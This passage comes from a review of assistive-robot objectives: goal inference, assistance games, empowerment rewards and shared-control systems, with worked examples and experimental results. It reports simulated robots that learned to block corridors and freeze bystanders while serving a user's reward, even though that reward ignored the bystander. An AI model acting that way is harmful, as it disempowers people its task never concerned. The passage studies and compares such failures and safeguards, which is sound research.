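Here J is the bystander's expected empowerment, summed over time with later steps discounted. Suppose the housemate has 3 bits of empowerment while the trolley stays where it was and 1.5 bits once it is in the corridor. Compared with a robot that does nothing, this robot reduces the housemate's empowerment by 1.5 bits at every step. Compared with a robot that also pushes trolleys into corridors, it doesn't reduce it at all. The measured loss therefore depends on which robot the designer chooses as the reference.

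Some actions raise the user's empowerment and lower the bystander's. Yang and colleagues prove that a robot disempowers the bystander if it picks these actions so much more often than the reference does that its other actions don't make up the loss. If the robot picks three more of them than the reference does and each lowers the bystander's empowerment by 0.5 bits, the bystander loses 1.5 bits. If the robot's other actions restore 0.4 bits, the bystander is still 1.1 bits worse off. The theorem doesn't cover how often a robot will face such choices, which depends on the building and the robot's abilities.

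### Four hundred small worlds

To find out how often the harm occurs, the researchers built Disempower-Grid, a set of simulated worlds with a user, a bystander and a robot. They generated 400 five-by-five grids and tested robots at four levels of capability. The weakest robot can only push blocks next to it. The strongest can move any block without being in the grid, and can freeze the bystander for several steps.

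Each robot learned from a reward for either the user's empowerment or the user reaching their goal. Yang and colleagues use the goal reward to represent goal inference, but they tell the robot the goal, so it never guesses wrong.

The strongest robot disempowered the bystander in 96% of layouts when it worked towards the user's goal and in 27% when it raised the user's empowerment. For the second-strongest robot, the figures were 58% and 31%. The two rewards did not differ significantly for the two weaker robots. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues report a range of 27–56% for the empowerment reward, so under that reward the harm was most common with one of the weaker robots. A robot that can push a block but not pull it back may be unable to undo the damage.

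One likely reason for the 96% is that people in these worlds can't walk through each other. A robot that knows where the user is going benefits from freezing anyone who might cross the user's path. If the robot instead tries to raise the user's empowerment, it benefits from freezing a bystander only when that leaves the user with more places to go, and a frozen person can also be an obstacle.

These percentages don't show how often a robot would harm bystanders in real homes. The program that generated the grids started the user in a confined spot, put blocks beside them, and kept the other blocks off the bystander's route. These layouts gave the user a lot to gain and the bystander a lot to lose.

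### How the harm happens

Yang and colleagues could watch the harm develop in four grids they designed by hand. The two people wanted to reach the same square and could both stand on it, so either could succeed without the other failing.

In the first grid, the robot freed the user by pushing a block into a hallway, which shut the bystander in. Stepping aside would have helped the user just as much. The robot could have pulled the block back afterwards, but its reward gave it no incentive to. In the second grid, the robot could push blocks but not pull them. It helped the user less than the first robot did but harmed the bystander about as much, so a weaker robot is not necessarily safer for others.

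In the third grid the robot moved blocks from outside the grid, and the bystander still lost empowerment. In the fourth it could also freeze the bystander, and it did so more often as training went on, although its reward did not depend on the bystander. The results were similar when the researchers replaced empowerment with discrete choice, entropic choice or the variance of the user's end positions.

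Yang and colleagues attribute the harm to bottlenecks that the robot can block, rather than to conflict between the two people's goals. They tested this on 110 versions of the first grid, made by moving the keys and goals. The robot disempowered the bystander in 106 of them, including versions where the two people wanted different things. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, and the robot could not push the block across it.

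A home has many such bottlenecks, including a narrow hall, a single bathroom or a lift. Real people can object in ways the simulated bystander couldn't. A housemate who found the corridor blocked would probably move the trolley or complain, though someone who is frail or has dementia might do neither.

### Adding up two people's empowerment

The simplest remedy is to reward the robot for the user's empowerment plus the bystander's. Yang and colleagues tried this in the 106 layouts where the bystander had lost out. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the rest. An appendix instead reports gains in 51 layouts and losses in 55, so it is safest to say that the bystander gained in about half. The gains were small, about 2% above the level with a robot that acted at random.

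Across the 106 layouts, protecting the bystander meant that the user reached their goal significantly less often than with a robot that served the user alone, while the bystander reached theirs more often. Yang and colleagues leave open whether this is a good tradeoff, since that depends on whose interests the robot should serve. They also doubt that the method would work with many bystanders, because the robot needs to know what actions each of them can take.

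A sum has another weakness, which a test with two people is unlikely to reveal. Suppose four people have 1 bit each, and the robot could give three of them a second bit by taking away the fourth person's only choice. The sum would rise from 4 bits to 6, so the robot takes that choice away.

### A total that protects people with little power

Heitzig and Potham propose combining each person's goal-attainment power into a total that would rule this out. As in that measure, making every goal harder to attain by the same factor must not change how situations rank. This condition and some milder ones leave three kinds of total. One adds up people's bits, as the joint reward does, and another adds up their effective numbers of options, each raised to some power. Both can grow without limit, so a large enough gain for one person can outweigh any loss to another.

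Their further requirement is that some losses must be impossible to make up in this way. Only the third kind of total meets it:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ · I)

Here, I is one person's power in bits, the sum runs over everyone, and ξ sets how much priority people with little power get in the total. As someone's power grows, their term shrinks towards zero, so their gains can improve the total only up to a limit.

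If the four people have 1 bit each and ξ = 2, each contributes 2^(−2) = 0.25 to the sum, so the sum is 1 and P is 0. If one person drops to 0 bits, their term alone becomes 1. The other three terms shrink as those people gain bits but never reach zero, so the sum stays above 1, P stays negative, and no gain to the other three can make up for the loss.

This protection weakens as the group grows. It holds against k other people with 1 bit each if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. With ξ = 2 and four others, the robot could take someone's last bit if each of the others ended up with more than 2 bits. To protect one resident against 30 others, ξ would have to be about 5.

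Larger losses of power can also be acceptable if the person has plenty left. With ξ = 2, a gain of 0.2 bits for someone who has only 1 bit outweighs another person's drop from 3 bits to 2. The paper's 2025 version sets ξ at 1 and describes the trade-off in terms of options. Taking one of a person's 20 options is acceptable if someone else with 20 gets at least two more, or if someone with 40 gets at least five more.

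The table applies both totals to the trolley, treating the bits as goal-attainment power and adding a third place to put it.

| What the robot does | User's power | Housemate's power | Sum | P with ξ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the trolley in the doorway | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1.91 |
| Pushes it into the corridor | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2.42 |
| Takes it to an empty room | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3.68 |

A robot that maximises either total would choose the empty room. A robot rewarded only for the user's power would value the room and the corridor equally, and would choose the corridor if it were quicker. If there is no empty room, a robot that maximises the sum leaves the user stuck, while one that maximises P frees the user but leaves the housemate worse off. The inequality-averse total may therefore serve a disabled user better than the joint reward, because it gives more weight to people who can do less.

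That weight depends on how the designer lists each person's goals. Listing the garden as eight spots raised a person's power from 1 bit to 3.17 bits without improving anything in their life. With ξ = 2, any small further gain in their power then counts about a twentieth as much. A housemate could lose protection just because the designer described their goals in more detail.

Heitzig and Potham have so far trained a robot with only one simulated person, so nobody knows how this total would affect the user in Yang's grids. They accept that such strong protection may seem extreme, but defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights, the idea that some choices belong to a person no matter how much others would gain by taking them away.

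### Losses that are not about movement

A bystander can also be worse off without losing any options. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of software assistants, counts people as affected if the assistant holds information about them or senses a space they share. A robot's camera could film a visitor without blocking their way, and in the grids this would not count as a loss to the visitor.

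People in care homes disagree about this kind of loss. According to *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026), clinicians may want detailed data while residents want strict limits on recording, and staff may value time-saving automation while families want human contact. Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, describe an earlier study of a bathroom camera that detects falls. When the older person asked it to stop filming, medical staff wanted to respect the request, but caregivers thought watching was part of their duty.

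Current software may not handle conflicts between people's values well. Han, Kim and Jo (2026), in *RobotValues*, tested ten models that can plan a household robot's actions on 8,707 artificial scenes of such conflicts. The models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines over privacy. When told to put a different value first, they chose the wrong action about 80% of the time. A housemate who asked a robot running one of these models to put their privacy first might see little change.

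### Whose robot is it?

In a family home, the inequality-averse total will often favour a disabled user, who usually has the fewest options. In a care home, it could send the user's robot to help someone else. Suppose the robot's owner has 2 bits of power, a neighbour has none, and an hour of help would add 1 bit for either. With ξ = 2, helping the owner raises P by 0.07 bits and helping the neighbour raises it by 1.77. The robot would therefore help the neighbour, and an owner who bought it to avoid waiting for staff would still have to wait for help.

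That would be reasonable for a robot that a ward owns and shares among its patients, but it is much harder to justify for a robot that belongs to one person. People who can use their hands don't first have to check whether a neighbour needs their help more. If a robot arm does for its user what hands do for others, making it optimize the total for everyone would hold disabled people to a stricter standard than anyone else. But a user's robot still shouldn't shut a housemate in a room, just as people with working hands may not.

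Heitzig and Potham suggest an arrangement closer to this, in which the robot helps its own user but may take an action only if it doesn't expect people's total power to fall below its present level in the long run. The robot could still push the trolley into the corridor, because P rises even though the housemate loses half their power. Protecting the housemate would require a separate limit for each person. If those limits are too strict, the robot may have no permitted actions left, since almost any use of a narrow hall briefly gets in someone's way.

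Users have practical reasons to accept some limits. *Facilitating the Emergence of Assistive Robots to Support Frailty* (2025) recommends that the main user control the robot, but that it also be easy for carers to use and suit shared housing. Yang and colleagues quote Henry Evans, a researcher with quadriplegia who uses assistive robots, as saying that people won't use a device regularly unless it "makes the caregiver's life a lot easier". A carer who has to climb over the trolley every morning may switch the robot off.

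## How do the approaches compare, and can they be combined?

A robot that correctly infers a person's goal will usually help faster than one that only keeps their options open, but keeping options open works better when the robot is wrong about the goal. Researchers have therefore begun to combine the approaches. The combinations they have tested with people mostly restrict how much control the robot takes. Rules that directly stop a person's power from falling are still proposals.

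| | Goal inference | Assistance games | Ratings and corrections | Empowerment objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the robot must know | The possible goals and how people act for each | The same, plus what each outcome is worth to the person | Which features of its behaviour might matter | What the person can do and what it leads to, and for goal-attainment power, a list of goals |
| What data it needs | Commands or demonstrations | Commands, answers and orders | Comparisons, scores or pushes | A simulator, or records of actions and results |
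| How it fails | It becomes confident in the wrong goal | It does the same, and then stops deferring | It rewards something that merely accompanied what people liked | It counts useless options and resists commitments |
| What keeps the person in control | A limit on the robot's share of control | The robot's doubt about the goal | People's dislike of losing control, if they notice it | The reward itself, if it measures the effect of the person's own actions |
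| Tests with real people | On physical arms, mostly with non-disabled people | In a video game, and in simplified form on a physical arm | On physical arms, including a few disabled users | In computer games, cursor control and a coding assistant |

Goal inference has the strongest evidence from physical robots, partly because it is easy to test. Researchers can ask someone to pick up a cup and time them. It is harder to measure whether that person could have done something else, because researchers can't observe actions the person didn't take.

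### One decision, four robots

Suppose a person wants one of two doors opened. A robot can immediately open the one they more likely want, or take longer and open both. Opening only one is worth 1 to the person if it is the door they want and 0 if it isn't. Opening both is worth 0.8 whichever door they want.

A robot that acts on its best guess always opens one door. At 60% confidence, this is worth 0.6 on average, 0.2 less than opening both. A robot playing an assistance game compares the two options and opens both doors until its confidence passes 80%. An empowerment robot always opens both, because two open doors give the person 1 bit of influence over where they go, while one gives none. At 99% confidence, opening both is worth 0.19 less on average to the person than opening only the likelier door.

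The behaviour of a robot trained on ratings depends on what the raters noticed. Suppose they watch pairs of trips, one where the robot opens a single door and one where it opens both, and pick the trip that went better. If the robot's guesses are right 70% of the time, the single door wins 70% of the comparisons. A reward based only on the robot's choice would then favour opening one door, even though opening both is worth more on average (0.8 against 0.7), because the comparisons don't record how much better each trip was. If the raters instead scored each trip by what it was worth, the robot would learn to open both. If they saw only trips on which the guess was right, the only difference they could notice would be the wait, so the robot would learn to open one.

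### When the robot's belief is wrong

So far, the robot's confidence has matched how often it was right. The last row of this table shows the results when it doesn't. The other figures are the average value to the person.

| Robot's confidence | How often it is right | Backs its best guess | Assistance game | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
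| 99% | 99% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 99% | 70% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

In the last row, the assistance game doesn't protect against a wrong guess, because the robot has no uncertainty to make it cautious. On a trip where the guess is wrong, the two robots that open one door each earn 0, while the empowerment robot still earns 0.8.

This protection makes the average outcome worse if errors are rare. Suppose the robot's 99% confidence is accurate except on trips when the person's commands mislead it, and on those it always picks the wrong door. Always opening both is better on average only if such trips make up more than 19% of the total. If opening the wrong door also did harm worth −1, the threshold would fall to 9%. The case for empowerment therefore depends on how often the robot's model fails, how much harm a wrong guess does, and whether the wanted door is one of the two.

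The robot's belief can also become wrong when the person changes their mind. *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* (2024) shows that a robot of the kind Javdani and colleagues built adds up evidence over time, so there is no limit to how far it can lag behind a change of goal. In the earlier example with two cups, someone who has pushed left 20 times has to push right 20 times before the robot rates the cups as equally likely. If the designer caps the robot's belief at 95%, three pushes are enough.

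Users can correct a robot's wrong inference sooner if they can see what it has inferred. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of a robot arm that has inferred that its user wants a tissue. The most efficient movement towards the tissue might also lead towards a cup, in which case the user cannot tell which object the robot has inferred. The proposed robot instead moves in a way that clearly indicates the tissue, so the user can adjust their commands if the inference is wrong.

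### Adding control to the reward

The simplest combination is a weighted sum:

reward = worth of the outcome + w × the person's empowerment in bits

With w = 0.1, opening both doors earns 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, so the robot waits until it is 90% confident before it opens only one. With w = 0.2 or more, it always opens both. A small weight therefore protects against slight overconfidence, but not against a robot that is 99% confident and wrong.

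The choice of measure matters as well as the weight. If the robot uses effective empowerment and the person goes to the garden 99% of the time, two open doors are worth only 0.08 bits. With w = 0.1, the threshold rises only from 80% to 80.8%, so someone with a strong habit would get almost no protection when they wanted to go elsewhere.

Du and colleagues built a weighted sum for their Lunar Lander copilot, which hovered when the weight was too high. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, penalise the robot's share of control instead. Their program, BRACE, learns what share to take from a reward that includes, near a target,

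2.5 × α × p − 1.5 × α²

where α is the robot's share and p is the probability of the likeliest goal. If nothing else mattered, the best share would be about 0.83p, or 42% when p is 0.5 and 79% when it is 0.95. Other terms reward progress and penalise collisions.

Twelve people used a game controller to steer a cursor past obstacles to a target. BRACE's share of control averaged 28% at the start of a movement and rose to 74% as the goal became clear. People succeeded in 98.3% of trials with BRACE and 72.1% without help. In a separate comparison, a program trained without the penalty on the robot's share of control helped too much and performed worse. The paper's robot-arm experiments used simulated people. The possible targets were known in advance, so the experiments do not show what BRACE would do if a person's goal were not among them.

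Farhadi and colleagues also prove that the robot's best share falls as the goal becomes less certain. The proof depends mostly on the assumption that extra help is worth more for the person's true goal than for the average goal. The result applies only to help aimed at a particular goal, so a robot that is unsure which door someone wants can still help a great deal by opening both.

A penalty on the robot's share of the movement keeps the person involved in it, while a bonus for empowerment keeps destinations open to them. In the two-door example, the robot does all the opening either way, so the penalty would not favour either choice.

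### Setting limits instead of weights

A designer could also set a floor on the person's power. With a floor of 1 bit, the robot would have to open both doors however confident it was. Heitzig and Potham mention using the person's initial power as the floor instead. If both doors are shut at first, this floor has no effect, because opening one door does not reduce that power. If both are open, the floor stops the robot from shutting either.

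Heitzig and Potham warn that such a rule may be impossible to satisfy. If one of the open doors jams, the robot may have no action that keeps the person's power at its starting level, so the designer has to specify what it should do then. They suggest the rule only in passing and instead analyse robots that try to increase human power.

The closest existing system limits how often the robot intervenes. *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy* (2021) gives a copilot a budget of interventions and penalises it once the budget runs out. A second version penalises every intervention and can adjust the penalty automatically to meet a target. But counting interventions treats them all alike, even though pushing someone through the wrong door once can matter more than nudging them away from a wall a dozen times.

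McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, object that intervening is not bad in itself. Their copilot overrides the person only if its own action is better for every possible goal. It calculates

A = (goals for which the copilot's action is better − goals for which the person's is better) / number of goals

and intervenes only when A = 1. Suppose a wheelchair user might want the kitchen or the garden. Steering them towards the kitchen is better for one goal and worse for the other, so A = 0 and they stay in control. Steering them away from a flight of stairs is better for both, so A = 1 and the copilot takes over.

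Eight people tried the selective copilot in Lunar Lander. They reported more autonomy with it than with a copilot that was always active, and preferred it to both the always-active copilot and playing unaided. McMahan and colleagues also prove that their rule does not make a nearly perfect pilot worse.

The rule protects only the goals on its list. If stopping at the top of the stairs to talk to a neighbour isn't on the list, the copilot may steer the person away. Adding more goals makes this less likely, but one unusual goal can then block help that would be useful for all the others. In Farhadi and colleagues' simulated arm task, the robot had to work out which of three similar-looking bins the person wanted. This kind of copilot succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 86% for BRACE.

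### Switching when no known goal fits

Du and colleagues suggested switching to empowerment when a wrong guess about the person's goal leaves them stuck, but did not build a robot that does so. Such a robot could switch when Zurek and colleagues' check detects a missing goal.

*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to combining the approaches. A language model reads a description of the scene and proposes goals, such as opening the oven. The program collects proposals until no more than 5% of them have come up only once. It then compares the person's joystick commands with the movement the robot would make for each goal. If all these movements point more than 90° away from the person's command, the robot returns full control to the person, and the language model takes the failure into account when it proposes new goals.

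In a crowded kitchen, some goal will often lie within 90° of the person's command, so this check will miss many wrong guesses. Two other limits make those guesses less harmful. The robot's belief in a goal cannot exceed 95%, and the robot takes no control until that belief passes 80%. Even then, its share of control is 10%. If the robot's command is at right angles to the person's and equally strong, the arm's direction changes by only about 6°.

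Twelve people from a university campus used the system on a real arm. They succeeded about as often and as quickly as when they steered unaided, but spent less time operating the joystick. Eleven preferred it to three alternatives, and the other person preferred to steer unaided. Two of the alternatives, SAPS and Casper, had improved on unaided control in their developers' own studies, but participants in this study complained that SAPS often resisted them and that Casper kept interrupting with wrong guesses.

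On unfamiliar tasks, participants had to steer the robot through the whole first attempt. The language model then used their movements to write code for the next one, and by the third attempt everyone succeeded. This approach suits people who can steer the robot but find it tiring. Someone who cannot complete the task alone may get no help when the robot returns full control to them. Switching to empowerment could help them more, by removing obstacles while they show the robot what they want.

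### Weighting goals by how likely they are

Heitzig and Potham also propose a middle ground between empowerment and assistance games. Instead of counting every listed goal equally, the robot would weight each one by its belief that the person has it, which for one person would give

power = log₂ Σ P(g) · C(g)^ζ

where P(g) is the probability of goal g, C(g) is how reliably the person could attain it and ζ sets how much reliability matters. By changing how fast the beliefs adapt, a designer could make the robot behave more like one approach or the other.

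In the two-door example, with Heitzig and Potham's preferred value of ζ = 2, opening only the likelier door contributes p to the sum, while opening both contributes 0.8² = 0.64. The robot therefore opens only one door once it is 64% confident, compared with 80% in the assistance game. It is less cautious because squaring the attainability makes a slower route to both places count for less than it is worth.

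A designer could compensate by mixing the robot's belief with equal weights for both doors. If the belief makes up 28% of the mixture or less, the robot opens both doors even when it is certain. If the belief makes up 50%, the robot opens only one door when its belief in that door exceeds 78%. Goals missing from the list would still get no weight. Heitzig and Potham have not built or tested this combination, so these figures come only from the formula.

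### Letting the person set the terms

The dial that Collier and colleagues gave people is the most direct way to let them decide how much a robot helps. Farhadi and colleagues included a similar control in their cursor experiment. People who adjusted the robot's share themselves succeeded in 86.8% of trials, more often than without help but less often than with BRACE. Their trials took 4.5 seconds on average, compared with 8.4 without help and 3.3 with BRACE, so manual adjustment saved about three quarters as much time as BRACE did. However, the trials were so short that people had little time to adjust anything.

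A lasting setting would take less effort. The person could tell the robot to open a single door only when it is at least 95% sure. This is the same as choosing w = 0.15 in the weighted sum, so the designer would not have to guess how much the person values having both doors open. Users of *WAFFLE* already set a similar threshold. But a threshold works only if the robot's confidence is accurate, so the robot should also record how often its confident guesses are wrong.

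### Choices for a feeding arm, a wheelchair and a home robot

On a feeding arm, goal inference is a reasonable way to choose the next piece of food, because most of the options are in the camera's view. The designer has to decide when the robot should ask the user. If a question takes 5 seconds and a wrong piece wastes 60, the robot should ask when its chance of being wrong is above 1 in 12. For someone who needs 30 seconds to answer, the threshold is 1 in 2.

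Bringing the fork to the mouth needs a stricter rule. The designer should require a signal that the person has chosen, such as a nod or a button press, and keep this requirement out of the reward so that the robot cannot trade it for speed. The person can still choose an automatic setting. Tests should measure trust separately from convenience, because users of Song and colleagues' assisted arm rated it quicker and easier than a joystick but gave it lower scores for trust.

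A wheelchair moves continuously, and a mistake can injure someone within a second. The rule by McMahan and colleagues suits hazards such as stairs, which the user would want to avoid on the way to almost any destination. The designer has to choose which hazards count and give the user a way to approach one on purpose. For ordinary steering, the robot's share of control should be small or set by the user, and the designer should limit how confident the robot can become about the user's destination, so that the user can change course quickly. Someone with a tremor may need more help than this, because the rule won't correct a slip in an open room that is harmless for some destinations. The designer should measure the tremor and correct for it separately.

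Real driving tests are hard to run safely. *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints* (2025) used a simulated maze to study whether a safety controller affects people's sense of control, because of concerns about novices driving a real robot without assistance. A wheelchair designer would still need to find out whether users accept the same interventions when sitting in the chair.

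A home robot does so many kinds of work that nobody can list all the goals in advance, so it should mostly act on requests and ask when a mistake would be hard to undo. Measures of people's power would be more useful for limiting side effects, such as blocking a corridor or putting a walking frame out of reach. The designer has to choose whose power counts, how far ahead to calculate it and which activities to include. Each person in the home needs a separate limit. When every available action would break a limit, the robot could stop and ask the people affected.

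The user also has to say which tasks they want to keep doing themselves. The designer has to decide who may change these settings. If a carer can change them without the user's agreement, the user's control over the robot depends on the carer.
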